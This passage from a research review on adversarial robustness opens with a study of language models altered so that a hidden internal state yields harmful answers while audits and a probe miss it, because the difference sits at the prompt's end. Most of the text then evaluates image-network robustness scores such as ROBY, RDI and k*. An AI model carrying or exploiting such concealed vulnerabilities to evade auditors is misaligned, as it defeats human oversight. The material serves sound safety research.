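| Harmful answers after the internal change | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Latent vulnerability score | 0.22 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.71 | 0.08 → 0.22 |

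Judging by the first two rows, an auditor would treat each modified model like its original, but the last two rows show a clear difference between them. Random internal changes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the direction of the change mattered, as it does for images.

The change also came before the output in layer order. At the last word-piece of the prompt, the modified models' activations resembled those of an openly harmful model through the middle layers and returned toward the safe original only near the output. Jiang and colleagues had trained the models to have such activations, so their location isn't a discovery. It is more informative that the probe did not detect the difference, because it read activations averaged over the model's answer and the difference was at the end of the prompt. So a claim about a language model's representation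 has to specify the position in the text as well as the layer.

Whether a middle-layer representation led to a harmful answer also depended on the layers after it. When Jiang and colleagues copied the modified models' middle-layer activations into the original models, the originals gave harmful answers to 17%, 55% and 43% of requests, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% with their own activations. The later layers of the modified models had turned much the same internal state into refusals.

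Most of these tests changed the activations directly, and a vulnerable internal state matters less to ordinary users if nobody can exploit it through text. Only one model was tested with a text-only attack, which succeeded for 52% of requests on the modified version and 16% on the original.

Jiang and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They ran the same audit on four publicly released models with safety training and found no large gap in any. The clearest sign of one was in Qwen2.5-7B, which gave harmful answers to 16 of 60 requests after a targeted internal change and to 8 of 60 after a random one.

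## Whether well-separated classes make a network harder to attack

Attacks take time to run, and the results depend on which attack is used, so some researchers hope to judge a network's robustness from natural inputs alone. If each class forms a tight cluster far from the others, an attack should have to move a representation further to get it out of its class, which should make the network harder to attack. Researchers could then measure distances in a few seconds instead of running an attack.

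### Two scores that need no attack

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) propose one such score in *ROBY*, which appeared in a journal in 2022. They define a class's spread as the average distance from its members to its mean. For each pair of classes, they add the two spreads and subtract the distance between the class means, then average the results over all pairs. A low score should mean a robust network.

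In the earlier worked example, the members of each class are 1.41 from their mean and the means are 8 apart, so the pair's score would be 1.41 + 1.41 − 8 ≈ −5.17. ROBY also rescales its quantities within each network so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This makes networks hard to compare, because class spreads of 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 10, 20 and 30 in another both become 0, 0.5 and 1.

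Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *RDI*, and propose the Robustness Difference Index as a replacement:

RDI = (between − within) / max(between, within)

"Within" is the average spread of the classes, and "between" is the average distance from a class mean to the mean of all the class means. RDI ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value should indicate a robust network. In the worked example, "between" is 4 and "within" is 1.41, so RDI is 0.65. Multiplying every activation by ten would not change RDI, so it needs no rescaling.

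RDI groups images by the label the network predicts, so a truck misclassified as a bird is grouped with the birds. Song and colleagues argue that predicted labels reflect the boundary the network has learned. They say their vectors come from the penultimate layer, but each vector has one entry per class. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate units, so the vectors must be what this report calls class scores.

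Even with predicted labels, RDI depends little on where the boundary between two clusters lies. In the two-unit network described earlier, cat pictures have scores around (6, 4) and dog pictures around (2, 12). Adding 1.5 to every dog score reduces the distance from the center of the cat cluster to the boundary from 1.41 units to 0.35, which makes the cat pictures much easier to attack. But RDI stays the same as long as no natural picture changes label, because the distances between pictures don't change.

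### How well the scores track attack success

Chen and colleagues calculated ROBY for ten networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Its correlation with PGD's success rate was between 0.89 and 0.98, and they reported that calculating it took 1% as long as running the attack.

Song and colleagues tested RDI on five image datasets, with six or seven networks for each, and on five networks that recognise spoken commands. For the image networks, they averaged the success of four attacks: PGD, Carlini-Wagner, Square and a version of FGSM with a random first step. In every dataset, RDI ranked the networks in the same order as attack success did. RDI took an average of 4.4 seconds per network, compared with 133 seconds for PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, RDI took 9 seconds and ROBY took 220.

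Song and colleagues also publish the figures for each network, from which the correlations in the table can be calculated. A value of 1 means the measure tracks accuracy under attack perfectly, and a negative value means accuracy under attack tends to fall as the measure rises.

| Dataset | ROBY | RDI | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.33 | 0.92 | −0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.22 | 0.97 | −0.38 |
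| CIFAR-10 | −0.04 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Spoken commands | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.30 |

In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the Euclidean version of ROBY had correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 on the first three datasets, but here it is useless or slightly misleading. The two teams used different attacks and partly different networks, and they may have rescaled ROBY differently. Still, a second team may not reproduce a near-perfect correlation reported in the paper that introduces a measure, and the evidence for RDI also comes from its developers.

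On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a network's ordinary accuracy predicts its accuracy under attack better than RDI does. This is partly because Song and colleagues count every wrong answer on a perturbed image as a successful attack, apparently including images that the network got wrong before they were perturbed. Ordinary accuracy can't explain RDI's results on the other datasets, where more accurate networks are either no more robust or tend to be less robust.

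A bigger worry is that the attacks were weak. On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.3 fooled these undefended networks on only 51% to 80% of images, whereas the same budget was enough to reduce the accuracy of Asadi and colleagues' VGG16 to 4%. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 0.1, but PGD took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move at most a quarter of that distance from its starting point. A more thorough attack might have fooled all the networks on nearly every image, leaving almost no differences between them for RDI to predict.

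Adversarial training offers another test, because it usually makes a network far more robust. Song and colleagues report that this training raised RDI in almost every network. ROBY ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 among the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but adversarial training typically lowered it by only about 0.01. By ROBY, an adversarially trained LeNet (0.49) would be less robust than an undefended ResNet-101 (0.21).

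### Eight encoders with the same architecture

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared eight image encoders in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. Seven had learned from images without labels, and the eighth had ordinary supervised training. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so differences in architecture can't explain the results.

They measured the distances within and between CIFAR-10 classes and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. This is direct evidence against the hypothesis, though it comes from one dataset and eight encoders. The result may also reflect the choice of layer, because they measured distances in the encoder's 2,048-number representation, whereas RDI uses class scores.

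Two other quantities did better. Let f and f′ be the encoder's representation before and after an attack, and l and l′ the class scores. The direction ratio is

D = mean(1 − cos(l, l′)) / mean(1 − cos(f, f′))

and the magnitude ratio is

M = mean‖l − l′‖ / mean‖f − f′‖

D compares how much the scores and the representation change direction, and M compares how far they move. M is therefore a kind of amplification factor for the readout alone.

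Çağatan and colleagues used D and M to predict what percentage of its accuracy each network lost under a weak FGSM attack. Their *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* gives the fitted equations. A frozen encoder keeps its original weights while a linear readout learns the task, and fine-tuning retrains the encoder too.

| Dataset and training | Predicted loss (%) | Variance explained |
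|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frozen | 40.4 + 6.6D + 3.4M | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, frozen | 51.9 + 8.6D + 2.5M | 85% |
| ImageNet, frozen | 2.9 + 33.2D + 1.5M | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 41.5 − 2.8D − 5.2M | 52% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 42.0 − 7.8D + 1.6M | 5% |

With frozen encoders, networks lost more accuracy when the readout magnified the change it received. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a direction ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. After fine-tuning, the correlations with accuracy loss changed sign, except for M on CIFAR-100. SwAV's direction ratio was 1.7, still above average, but it lost only 17% of its accuracy, the least of the eight encoders.

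Each equation uses two ratios and was fitted to only eight networks. Even ratios unrelated to robustness would explain 29% of the variance on average, and a fit as good as the one for ImageNet would occur by chance about one time in eight. Çağatan and colleagues caution that the results are specific to FGSM. Both ratios also describe what an attack did to the network, so they can't be calculated without running one.

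Fine-tuning also changed which encoders were most robust. For attacks that perturb each image separately, encoders' accuracy losses on ImageNet and on other datasets had a rank correlation of 0.79 when the encoders were frozen, but 0.12 after fine-tuning.

### How attacks break up class clusters

Averages can hide the shape of a class. A class split into three tight groups on different sides of another class would have a large within-class distance, although a readout might still recognise every member. The k\* distribution of Kotyan and colleagues is designed to show such splits. For each input, they take the rank of its first neighbour from another class and divide it by the size of the input's own class. They then look at how these values are distributed across the class:

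- In a fractured class, most values are low, because the members form small groups with other classes in between (skewness above 0.5).
- In an overlapped class, the values are spread fairly evenly (skewness from −0.5 to 0.5).
- In a clustered class, most values are high, because most members lie deep inside a single group (skewness below −0.5).

In an ordinary ResNet-50, 935 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes were fractured and only 9 were clustered, although the network classified 76% of images correctly. The next table shows how PGD affected this network and an adversarially trained version.

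| Training and PGD budget | Average k\* value | Fractured classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 0.12 | 935 | 76% |
| Ordinary, 2/255 | 0.06 | 980 | 0% |
| Ordinary, 8/255 | 0.04 | 996 | 0% |
| Adversarial, no attack | 0.07 | 975 | 65% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.05 | 983 | 51% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.03 | 996 | 17% |

The attack broke up the classes in both networks, and at 2/255 it did so about equally, even though one network got every image wrong and the other got half of them right. k\* measures whether images of the same class are still near each other, which they can be even in the wrong class region. In a smaller test with 16 broad categories, the average k\* for attacked cars in the ordinary network rose from 0.18 at 2/255 to 0.36 at 8/255. The stronger attack seems to have moved the cars together, like the clumps of perturbed deer that Mao and colleagues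 plotted.

Contrary to the hypothesis, adversarial training increased fracturing on natural images in all three architectures tested. The number of fractured classes rose from 935 to 975 in the ResNet-50, from 650 to 895 in a wide ResNet and from 652 to 823 in a vision transformer. But the adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on natural images, and less accurate networks generally had more fractured classes.

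A later comparison, *Linking Robustness and Generalization* (Kotyan, Chen and Vargas, 2024), looks more favourable to the hypothesis. It examined the networks in RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and found that those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have less fractured classes. On CIFAR-10, the average skewness was 0.38 for networks built to resist L∞ attacks and 1.76 for networks built to resist corruptions such as noise. (The published counts of fractured classes show the opposite pattern, but they are hard to reconcile with these averages, so two rows may have been swapped.) On ImageNet the two groups hardly differed, at 1.21 and 1.14.

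Among the RobustBench networks, fracturing also fell as accuracy on natural images rose. The trend may reflect how well a network has learned its classes in general, rather than anything specific to attacks.

### Boundary distance and amplification

Su and colleagues studied what amounts to the extreme case, in which long training had shrunk each class almost to a point and left the class means equally far apart. Separation could hardly be better, yet PGD still fooled their undefended networks. Adversarially trained networks collapsed in the same way on natural images, but their perturbed images formed clusters aligned with the natural ones. Tight, distant natural clusters are therefore compatible with both vulnerability and robustness. (The triplet loss that Mao and colleagues added improved robustness, but it acted on perturbed images, so it doesn't show that separating natural images is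 enough.)

Separation leaves out how far a small change to the input can move the representation. Let d be the distance from an input's representation to the nearest class boundary, and let L be the largest amplification factor of any change near that input. A perturbation δ moves the representation by at most L‖δ‖, and the representation has to move at least d before the label can change. An attack can therefore succeed only if

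‖δ‖ ≥ d / L

The input has a safe radius of at least d/L, meaning that no smaller perturbation can change its predicted class. At the penultimate layer, d is the margin-based distance given earlier, calculated for the nearest rival class.

The table shows the bound for two made-up networks.

| Network | Distance to boundary | Largest amplification | Guaranteed safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
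| First, with all activations multiplied by 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Second | 6 | 24 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the activations by ten moves the classes ten times as far apart but doesn't make the network harder to attack, because the attack's effect on the activations also grows tenfold. The second network's representations are twice as far from the boundary as the first network's were before scaling, but its guaranteed radius is only half as large. The second network might still be harder to attack in practice, since d/L is only a lower bound on the perturbation needed to cross the boundary.

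Uniform stretching doesn't change RDI, because RDI is a ratio, but uneven stretching can raise it. Suppose we multiplied a network's class scores by 100 and passed them through softmax. Almost every natural picture would then produce a vector with one entry near 1 and the rest near 0. Pictures with the same predicted label would have nearly identical vectors, so RDI would rise to almost 1. Yet the network would still give every picture, natural or perturbed, the same label as before. The extra separation would come from stretching the region near the class boundary by a large factor.

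This may explain why the evidence is so mixed. Among networks with similar training that amplify perturbations about equally, those that keep natural inputs further from the boundary should be more robust, and separation could be a reasonable proxy for that distance. Separation should predict little about robustness when the networks differ mainly in amplification. Adversarial training probably creates this kind of difference, since Engstrom and colleagues found that it made representations much harder to move.

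L is hard to calculate. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the largest possible gains of the individual layers, which Chen and colleagues note usually gives a loose bound. A large overestimate of L makes the guaranteed radius too small to be useful. Hein and Andriushchenko instead used the largest gain near a particular input, but obtained an exact formula only for networks with one hidden layer. A later method, CLEVER, estimates the local gain statistically, so it works on any network, but an estimate that is too low would make the network look safer than it is. The normalised displacement that Ismalej and colleagues measured reflects amplification, but measuring it requires attacking the network, which ROBY and RDI were meant to avoid.
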